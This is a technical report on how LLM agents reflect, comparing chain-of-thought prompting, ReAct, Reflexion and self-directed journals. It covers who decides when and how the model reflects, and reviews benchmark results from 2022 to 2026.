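# Chain-of-thought prompting, Reflexion and self-directed reflection in LLM agents

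## What reflection means in a language model agent, and who decides on it

Reflection, in a language model agent, is text that the model writes about its own problem, plan or past attempt in order to do better. In the two best-known methods, the designer decides when the model reflects. In chain-of-thought prompting (2022), the prompt asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In Reflexion (2023), a program around the model has it write a short account of each failed attempt and includes that account in the prompt for the next one. Other designers give the model somewhere to write notes, or room to think, and let it decide whether to use them. It is still unclear which arrangement solves problems better, for which models and tasks, and with how much computation, partly because most experiments compare one arrangement with no reflection.

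### From next tokens to an agent

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. The prompt is the text that a person or program supplies at the start. The prompt and everything the model adds to it must fit in the context window, which is the text the model can process at once.

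Writing out intermediate results can help a model because each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a written result becomes an input to whatever follows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens a model to a function from a prompt to an answer, with nothing carried over from one call to the next. A lesson drawn from reflecting on a failed attempt is therefore lost unless something outside the model copies it into the next prompt.

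The code that does such copying is the scaffold, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. It builds the prompts, reads the answers, runs tools and tracks the state of the task. With a scaffold, a model becomes an agent. The model writes a request such as "run the tests", the scaffold carries it out and adds the output to the context, and the model continues until it stops or hits a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where code fixes the path in advance, from agents proper, where the model directs its own process and tool use. By that distinction, Reflexion is a workflow, even if it runs an agent inside it.

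### Four decisions

The term "reflection" comes from psychology and fits a language model only loosely. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) defines human reflection as improving one's internal knowledge by explaining, appraising and revising one's beliefs. Prompted reflection changes only the text in the context window, not the model's parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues call the term "reflection" somewhat anthropomorphic and say it is debatable whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

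It is easier to ask who controls it. Somebody has to settle four things:

1. Whether to reflect on this task at all.
2. When to do it: before the first attempt, in the middle, or after a failure.
3. In what form: numbered steps, a critique, a diary entry, one line or three pages.
4. What to keep, meaning which of these texts the model will see again later.

The decision to reflect can come from the person who writes the prompt, the programmer of the scaffold, or the model while it works. In every case the model writes the reflection itself, so even a strict design leaves it a good deal to do.

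### One failing test, handled three ways

*AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools* (Reed, Sugimura and Zangari, 2025) reports a real run in which a function that should have returned the price of a basket of books as 4080 cents returned 4079. This can happen when code holds the price in dollars, multiplies by 100 and drops the fraction, because Python computes 40.8 × 100 as 4079.9999999999995. Rounding the result, or counting in whole cents from the start, would fix the error.

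With chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains the task plus either worked examples or a sentence like "Let's think step by step". The model writes about the discounts, then about the conversion to cents, then writes the function. The function probably comes out right if the conversion step mentions rounding error, and fails otherwise. Chain-of-thought prompting on its own never runs the test, so the process ends there even if the function is wrong. A person can paste the failure into a new prompt, and the model will then reason through it step by step.

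In Reflexion, the scaffold gets a function from the model and has an evaluator judge it, here by running the tests. It then prompts the model again, this time to explain what went wrong. The model might write, "I cut off the fraction when converting to cents; round instead." The scaffold stores this sentence and starts a new trial, a complete fresh attempt, with the sentence included in the prompt. The programmers made all four decisions before anyone had seen the bookshop problem.

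An agent that edits files and runs tests in a loop can be given an optional journal as one more tool, with commands to write, search and read entries. When it sees 4079, the agent may fix the rounding without writing anything, or it may search for earlier entries about prices. In the run that Reed and colleagues describe, an agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an entry that called the failure "a classic off-by-one cent error" and then solved the problem. They interpret this as writing that broke a deadlock. But the entry already contains the diagnosis, so the agent could equally have found the answer first and then noted it down.

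| Decision | Chain-of-thought prompting | Reflexion | Optional journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Prompt writer: always | Scaffold: after each failed trial | Model |
| When | Prompt writer: before the answer | Scaffold: between trials | Model, at any point |
| Form | Prompt writer, by instruction or example | Programmer, through the reflection prompt | Model, within the fields the tool offers |
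| What to keep | Nothing, unless someone copies it | Scaffold, which feeds it to later trials | Model, by choosing what to write and look up |

### Degrees of self-direction

The agents had something close to a free choice about writing in the journal, but they were advised to search old entries, so the last column of the table makes using the journal look more voluntary than it was. Reed and colleagues write that their agents had "no instruction on when to use collaborative tools", and the instructions they print are mostly an invitation to write when the agent feels like it or to ignore the journal entirely. But the same page also includes the line "You should check what work has already been done" and a list of things worth recording, such as a frustrating bug or a quick win.

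The names and descriptions of tools also influence whether an agent reflects. The journal in that experiment was a modified copy of an open-source tool that once had a field called "feelings". *private-journal-mcp v2.0.0* (Claude, 2026), a release note the model wrote at the developer's request, reports that one agent said it read the name as "emotional processing only" and would use a field called "reflections" constantly. The developer renamed the field. Because this is one agent's account of its own habits, with no count of entries before and after the change, it illustrates the influence of names more than it proves it.

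Commercial products mix prescription and choice in a similar way. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model decides what to write into its files, how to organise them and what to delete, but the tool automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress along the way. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes how Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much, though the developer's effort setting and phrases like "Please think hard before responding" shift that choice.

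Training is harder to see from outside. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) separates prompting methods, which draw out reflective behaviour that the base model already has, from training methods, which try to build it in. If developers have rewarded a model for checking its work, usually through reinforcement learning, checking that seems spontaneous is partly the result of a decision they made months earlier.

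People program or instruct every language model agent, so in one sense no agent's reflection is wholly its own. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, face the same problem with agents that improve themselves. They look at whether the agent or an outside mechanism exercises control while the agent is learning, and they treat the cases as a spectrum. That test seems workable for self-directed reflection too. An agent that can leave the journal unopened, and sometimes does, directs its own reflection in a way that an agent inside Reflexion's loop does not, whatever shaped its inclinations.

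### Where the contrast comes from

This report takes its contrast between prescribed and free reflection from Reed and colleagues, two of them at the company 2389 Research and one at the University of Illinois Chicago. In September 2025 they described a "prescriptive paradigm" in language model research, made up of detailed prompts, formal planning, fixed tool interfaces, and "prescribed Chain-of-Thought steps". They contrasted it with their own open-ended design and asked what capabilities emerge when agents may use tools as they see fit.

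They discuss Reflexion separately, among methods in which a single agent reflects in private, and describe its memory as lasting "within single interactions". This understates how long the memory lasts, since Reflexion is designed to carry text from one trial to the next. Reflexion belongs on the prescriptive side with chain-of-thought when judged by the four decisions.

More importantly, they did not compare prescribed reflection with self-directed reflection. Their baseline was the same coding agent without a journal or message board, and the savings they found on hard problems are relative to that baseline. No arm used a chain-of-thought prompt or Reflexion. The baseline agent could also plan and debug in its own way, so the experiment is closer to a test of whether a self-directed agent benefits from having somewhere to write.

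Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed procedures to fail when the task or the model changes. A loop that relies on a correctness signal is of little use on a task without one, and a procedure that suits a weak model can become ineffective for a stronger one. Their best example for self-direction is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that picks its own next tasks and outperformed a curriculum designed by experts. But Voyager's way of learning each skill stayed fixed, and they concede that the general claim needs systematic study. In favour of fixed procedures, Anthropic notes that workflows are predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks, while autonomy raises costs and lets errors compound.

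Much of this disagreement seems to depend on how well people can predict what kind of reflection a task needs. When a function fails one test, they can predict fairly well that the agent should read the failure, find the cause and try again, but they know much less about what it will need during a week of work on an unfamiliar code base.

### Scores, temperature and equal cost

Programming tasks dominate this research because a test suite can judge the result. The standard early benchmark is HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released together with OpenAI's Codex model. The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single program from the model passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least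 one of k programs passes. To estimate it for a problem, Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n all fail. With ten samples of which three pass, pass@1 is 30%. Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

A pass is reliable only if the tests are thorough. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+, which adds roughly 764 tests per problem, because the original HumanEval tests miss errors in some programs. Pass@1 can also mislead when it is used to score an agent. An agent that writes a program, runs tests, rewrites it four times and submits the last version still gets a pass@1 score, even though it has made five attempts.

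Results also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting T that controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, they have about 99% and 1% at T = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at T = 2. A low temperature suits a single attempt. With many attempts, variety helps because only one of them has to work. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If reflection is compared with plain retrying at a temperature near zero, the model without reflection will mostly produce the same wrong function again, which makes the reflecting agent look better than it is. The temperature can't be adjusted on some recent models. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's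 *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

Retrying can greatly improve results even without reflection. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A fair baseline for a reflecting agent that gets five attempts is therefore the same model without reflection, given at least five attempts and the same access to the tests. Test access matters because most of the gain from retrying came from having a reliable way to check the answers. A variant of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the answer, but only 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own average token probability.

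Counting attempts is still crude, because reflections also use tokens. A better basis for comparison is a token budget, which limits how much text a method may generate or read, but the price of each kind of token also matters. Reed and colleagues give prices of $15 per million output tokens and $3 per million input tokens. Their baseline agent on Claude Sonnet 3.7 used an average of 388,732 tokens per problem, of which only 5,552 were output. Nearly all the rest were stored context that the agent reread each turn at a discount. A method that adds notes to the context can therefore use more tokens in total and still cost less, if the notes reduce the agent's output enough.

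## Chain-of-thought prompting

A few-shot prompt contains some solved problems, followed by the one the model has to solve. Chain-of-thought prompting began as a small change to the solved problems: their answers now include the steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a pair of prompts, shortened here:

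| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many now? The answer is 11. | Same question. Two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now? | Same question. |
| Model's reply | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

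The model continues the pattern in the prompt, so when that pattern puts steps before the answer, the model does the same. Neither prompt includes an instruction to reason.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question plus "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning. The second prompt contains the question, that reasoning and a phrase like "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school word problems. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

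The wording of the added sentence mattered a good deal. On MultiArith, the model solved 57.5% of the problems with "Let's think", but only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", both about the same as adding nothing. Badly matched worked examples were less effective than the single sentence. When Kojima and colleagues used examples from a multiple-choice commonsense test, the model solved only 27.0% of the MultiArith problems.

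### The 2022 results and what they depended on

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them on nearly all their arithmetic tests, with five families of models. The comparison arm was the same kind of few-shot prompt with bare answers. These are some of the GSM8K scores, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Bare answers | Worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
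| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored slightly lower than they did without chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues found that models needed around 100 billion parameters to benefit, but the method tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion, so the benefit seems to depend on model family as well as size. It also depended on the difficulty of the problem, as the largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with either standard or chain-of-thought prompting.

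All these models are long out of date, and their scores now matter mainly as background for three control experiments, each of which keeps one feature of a chain of thought and removes the rest. The scores below are for the largest LaMDA model. MAWPS is a set of mostly easier word problems. In the coin task, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone.

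| What the examples contain | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 6.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Full steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 |
| Equation only, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then full steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 50.2 |

The equation-only prompt tests whether the steps help only because they contain the right equation. It gave about half the benefit of full steps on MAWPS and none on GSM8K. One GSM8K problem concerns a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When prompted for only an equation, the model took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, then miscalculated the result. With full steps, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 and added the two scores.

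The dots test whether extra tokens are enough, regardless of their content. They gave no benefit, although the test is a little weak because the number of dots matched the length of the equation, not the much longer chain of thought. Putting the steps after the answer tests whether worked examples only help the model use relevant knowledge. If so, the order shouldn't matter much, but moving the steps removed nearly all of the gain. LaMDA's gain on GSM8K is only eight points, so the coin task is more convincing evidence. Its score rises from chance to nearly perfect with full steps and stays at chance with either control.

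### Why written steps add computation

The usual explanation starts with the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so a network with 80 layers can do at most about 80 operations that each depend on the previous one's result. It can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same for harder questions.

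Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token goes back in at the bottom of the stack as a finished result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made the argument exact. They consider transformers with a fixed number of layers that store numbers at a fixed precision, and describe what these can compute in terms of circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates:

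- With no written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve.
- With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided that the vectors representing its tokens grow with the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, the model writes down the value of one gate at a time.
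- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer is still confined to AC⁰.

Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is a serial problem, because each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the last one. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no circuit of fixed depth can track the cups as the series grows, even with more powerful gates. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this problem, two other serial problems and modular addition, which is easy to compute in parallel. On the serial problems, models without written steps needed a very deep network or failed altogether, while models that wrote their steps needed only a few layers.

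This account fits two of the 2022 controls well. In one, the model wrote dots instead of reasoning steps. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no intermediate results back to the bottom layer. In the other, the model wrote its steps after the answer, so they could not affect it.

But it can't be the whole explanation. Tracking a coin only requires working out whether the number of flips is odd or even, and Li and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this without writing out any steps. Yet LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, did no better than chance without them. The theorem describes what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but training on ordinary text may never produce that setting. The written steps probably helped on the coin task by breaking it into pieces the model had already learned to handle.

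### ReAct: thoughts between actions

A chain of thought alone gives the model no way to look things up, so if it misremembers a date in its second step, the later steps build on the wrong date. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) brought the method into agents by mixing thoughts and actions in one stream of text. To answer a question, the model writes a thought about what it needs to find out, then an action such as a Wikipedia search. The scaffold runs the search and adds the first five sentences of the article to the context, and the model then writes its next thought.

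An agent normally chooses from a set of actions A, given its context c. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. When the agent chooses a piece of text from L, called a thought, the context becomes (c, thought), but the environment doesn't change and the agent receives no observation.

For question answering, the human-written examples in the prompt had a thought before every action, so the timing was fixed. For two longer tasks, the household-chore text game ALFWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop, Yao and colleagues put thoughts at only a few points in the examples and let the model decide when to write its own. So in 2022 the model already made one of the four decisions, when to think, with the examples as a guide to suitable moments.

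With PaLM 540B, ReAct correctly answered 27.4% of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without search. ReAct did better at checking factual claims, with 60.9% correct against 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the multi-passage transcripts and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought prompting, and included loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. The best scores on the two tasks, 35.1% and 64.6%, came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over many sampled chains of thought and switching from one method to the other when the first seemed to be failing.

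In the household game and the shop, the baseline used the same prompts with the thoughts removed. ReAct completed 71% of the household tasks with the best of its six prompts, against 45% for the best actions-only prompt. The choice of examples made a big difference, since ReAct's weakest prompt completed only 48%. In the shop, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, against 30.1% for the baseline.

Yao and colleagues also tried a version with frequent thoughts that could only describe the state of the game and the current subgoal. Its best prompt reached 53%, 18 points below the version with freer thoughts. This is about the closest the early work comes to comparing prescribed with freer reflection. But the restricted thoughts also left out planning and common sense, such as where a household object is likely to be, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from timing.

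A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputes that the thoughts explain the gains at all. It attributes performance in ALFWorld to how closely the examples resemble the task, and reports that trivial changes, such as substituting synonyms, hurt performance. If this is right, whoever wrote the examples did much of the problem-solving in advance. This explanation doesn't account very well for the gap between ReAct and the actions-only version, which used the same examples, but it casts doubt on whether ReAct's results would carry over to tasks unlike those in the prompt.

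Thinking can also keep an agent from taking useful actions. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent did worse with explicit thinking than without it. In one, the agent worked through a calculation in its reasoning instead of calling the code tool, which would have got it right. In another, it decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up before searching. These are individual failures selected for study, so they don't show how often this happens.

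### Which tasks gain

To find out where chain-of-thought prompting helps, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went through 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared it with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. They don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because the chain of thought used more computation.

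Their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. Scores on GSM8K improved by as much as 66.9 points, while scores on common sense and reading comprehension questions barely changed. On MMLU, a large multi-subject exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. The equals sign helps show where the method is useful, but it can't serve as a rule for when to use it, because the sign may appear only in the response.

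To find out what the steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then answer straight from the plan, work through it step by step, or pass it to an interpreter or logic solver. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than just having one, which agrees with the serial-computation account. But the interpreter or solver beat both other methods in most settings. Wei and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of this kind when they added a calculator to PaLM's chains of thought and its GSM8K score rose from 56.9% to 58.6%. An agent that can run code, as most coding agents can, therefore has less to gain from writing out arithmetic than a model that can't.

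Chain-of-thought prompting makes models perform worse on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on six tasks from psychology in which people do worse when they think out loud. Models also did worse with a chain of thought on three of them: learning a hidden statistical pattern, recognising images, and sorting items by a rule that has exceptions. On the other three, it made no difference or helped. In a typical pattern-learning task, people see strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar and then judge whether new strings fit it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people judge the new strings more accurately by intuition than by looking for explicit rules.

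The largest drop, which is often quoted, comes from *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. On one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering without a chain of thought. The two models were trained differently, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, as comparing one model with and without it would.

More recent work also finds that the effect depends on the type of question. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helps on questions about social intent, where the literal reading is usually wrong. It hurts on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was right but further reasoning led it to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that longer deliberation is correlated with failure on questions about what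 other people believe. Models thinking longer about harder questions could explain this correlation, but capping the number of thinking tokens improved the results, which suggests that the length itself does some damage.

### Asking each question 25 times

Most of these studies ask each question once. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 25 times under each condition. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, another said "Think step by step", and a default condition added no instruction, so the model could answer in any format.

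The table gives the change from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt, in percentage points. A question counts as perfect if the model got it right all 25 times.

| Model | Average accuracy | Perfect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
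| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | no significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

The step-by-step prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score but left far fewer questions that it got right in all 25 trials, because it helped with hard questions and introduced occasional slips on easy ones. Even rare slips make a perfect run much less likely. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of getting it right in all 25 trials, and at 95% the chance is only 28%. Someone who asks a question once should care about the average, while a company that runs the same check thousands of times may prefer a model that is reliably right on the easy cases.

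Step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer on the ordinary models, or about 5 to 15 seconds. On the reasoning models they took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 seconds, with gains of around three points at best. Developers have trained reasoning models to think before answering, so these models already do most of what the prompt is meant to elicit.

Even on ordinary models, the measured gains come partly from the choice of baseline. Meincke and colleagues found that many of these models write out some reasoning without being asked. A baseline that instructs them to answer directly suppresses this reasoning, so the comparison measures the harm of forbidding steps along with the benefit of requesting them. For someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to an ordinary prompt, the more relevant baseline is the same prompt with no instruction either way, and the gain over that baseline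 should be smaller.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Some newer results look much more favourable to the old prompt. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built 967 questions that each chain together four facts, at least one of them mathematical. One asks which party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida*, a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees seven people can form. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country Ireland, the number 35 and the party Fine Gael. With four options to choose from, models scored as follows:

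| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 |

Gains of 18 to 28 points are hard to reconcile with the three-point gains that Meincke and colleagues measured on reasoning models. The most likely explanation is that the direct arm allowed the models little reasoning before they answered. If so, the experiment compares reasoning with very little reasoning, and doesn't show how much a step-by-step instruction helps a model that can already reason freely.

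The type of question also matters. *Omanic* extends MuSiQue, an older dataset of linked factual questions on which Sprague and colleagues had found no overall gain. The new questions all include a calculation. The benefit was also less consistent when the models had to answer without being given options. Qwen3-Max's exact-match score rose from 17.8% to 36.0%, Gemini's hardly changed, and Claude's fell from 20.7% to 14.8%.

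Gu and colleagues also tested models separately on the four component facts of each question. When a model answered all four correctly, a chain of thought raised accuracy on the full question by 21.9 points on average. When it got three of them wrong, the gain disappeared. Written steps can combine facts the model already has, but they can't supply a missing one. An agent needs to search for it, as ReAct does.

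*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) switches built-in thinking on and off in the same model, which avoids the mismatch between o1-preview and GPT-4o. On 77 questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), Claude Opus 4 scored 98.7% with thinking and 90.9% without, and GPT-5 scored 98.7% and 93.5%. GPT-5's difference is only four questions and could be chance, but on a larger set of past tests thinking clearly raised both models' scores, by 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues had found little or no benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on LSAT questions. Trained thinking may help where prompted steps did not, though the models have also changed since then. The 2026 paper also controlled thinking through a setting rather than a sentence in the prompt.

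### Which decisions the prompt makes

In the 2022 experiments, the prompt determined whether the model reasoned. Kojima and colleagues ended their baseline prompt with words like "The answer is", which left no room for steps, while their other prompt asked for steps. The prompt has less control over current models. Many reason by default, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites cases in which reasoning models kept thinking after being told to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given and started again. "Think step by step" is one of several influences on how much Claude thinks.

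The prompt also fixes the timing, by putting the steps before the answer. ReAct's sparse version is the exception.

Worked examples closely set the style of a model's reasoning, and small differences between them can affect accuracy. On the coin task, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. When Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them couldn't write examples that worked, but a third wrote examples that led the model to perform the task perfectly. The prompt "Let's think step by step" includes no examples, so the form of the reasoning and the point where it stops depend on the model. Kojima and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept writing unnecessary steps and changed it to a wrong one.

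Neither kind of prompt includes a way to keep the reasoning. In ReAct, the agent's earlier thoughts stay in the context while it works on a task, so it can refer back to its plan, but the scaffold discards them when the trial ends.

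## Reflexion

In Reflexion, the model writes an account of a failed trial, which is added to the prompt for the next one. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a verbal form of reinforcement learning because the text in the prompt changes after a failure, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning makes small changes to a model's parameters.

### The loop

The method has three parts. The actor attempts the task, either as a ReAct agent or with chain-of-thought prompting. The evaluator judges the attempt. The self-reflection model writes the account of the failure, and is usually the same language model as the actor with a different prompt. A run goes like this:

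1. The actor attempts the task, and the scaffold records the trajectory, which is the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations.
2. The evaluator gives a verdict, often just success or failure.
3. After a success, the run ends. After a failure, the scaffold shows the self-reflection model the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier reflections, and asks for a new one.
4. The scaffold adds the new reflection to the agent's episodic memory. The memory holds one to three reflections, depending on the task, and the oldest drops out when it is full.
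5. The scaffold resets the task to its starting state, and the actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

In symbols, if τ is the trajectory of the failed trial, r the verdict and mem the stored reflections, then

reflection = LLM(τ, r, mem).

Adding the memory mem to the agent's context c changes the probability distribution π(a | c) from which the agent picks its next action a. The memory is small because the models of 2023 had short context windows, and a long trajectory already filled much of the space.

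The evaluator differs from task to task:

- In ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, the game itself reports success, and a hand-written rule ends trials that are going badly. Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023), in an early draft of *Reflexion*, write the rule as a function h. It equals 1, meaning "stop and reflect", if the agent has repeated an action with the same result more than Ω times or has taken more than ε actions, and 0 otherwise. They set ε to 30. The rule replaces a person who would watch the agent and step in when it got stuck.
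- In HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia passages, the scaffold compares the agent's answer with the true one and accepts only an exact match.
- In programming, the model writes up to six tests of its own from the description of the problem, and the scaffold runs the program on them. The benchmark's hidden tests decide the final score.

### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate the loop with an ALFWorld task. The agent is in a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers and six shelves, and has to "examine the mug with the desklamp", which means holding the mug and switching on the lamp.

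In the first trial, the agent decides to find a mug first. It looks through the drawers and then comes to desk 1, where there is a mug and a lamp, among other things. It takes the mug and then plans to search for a lamp, although there is one on the same desk. On desk 2 it sees an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, writes "Now I find a desklamp (1)", and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. The game responds that nothing happens. The agent tries the same action again, and the trial ends in failure.

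In its reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it will go there next time. In the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. The same agent without reflection needed six trials.

The diagnosis is wrong, though. The order of the search didn't matter, because both objects were on the same desk, and in the successful trial the agent again took the mug before using the lamp. Its real mistakes were overlooking the lamp on desk 1 and imagining one on desk 2. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location.

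The wrong diagnosis probably came from the reflection prompt, which includes two worked examples. One concerns a bowl and a desk lamp in a room with the same list of furniture. Its sample reflection includes the sentence "I should have looked for the desklamp then looked for the bowl" and gives the lamp's location as desk 1. The agent's reflection repeats this human-written text almost word for word, with "mug" in place of "bowl". The copied advice worked because the lamp was on desk 1 in both rooms.

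### Results from 2023

Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, or 97%, within 12 trials. The same ReAct agent levelled off at about 75% when it reset and retried without writing reflections. Both agents solved about 63% in the first trial. The 97% includes every task solved in any of the 12 trials, so it is closer to pass@12 than to pass@1. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran Reflexion on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5 and saw a smaller rise, from 40.3% to 54.4% after three retries.

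Shinn and colleagues tested several models on 100 HotPotQA questions. In the rows marked "passages supplied", the prompt contained the relevant Wikipedia text, so the model only had to reason about it. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Actor | Model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | 30 | 55 |
| ReAct | GPT-3.5 | 26 | 38 |
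| ReAct | GPT-4 | 39 | 51 |
| Chain of thought, passages supplied | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | 60 | 77 |
| Chain of thought, passages supplied | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 71 |
| Chain of thought, passages supplied | GPT-4 | 68 | 80 |

*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ReAct experiment with GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose from 32% to 44% over five trials, the same 12-point gain as in the table.

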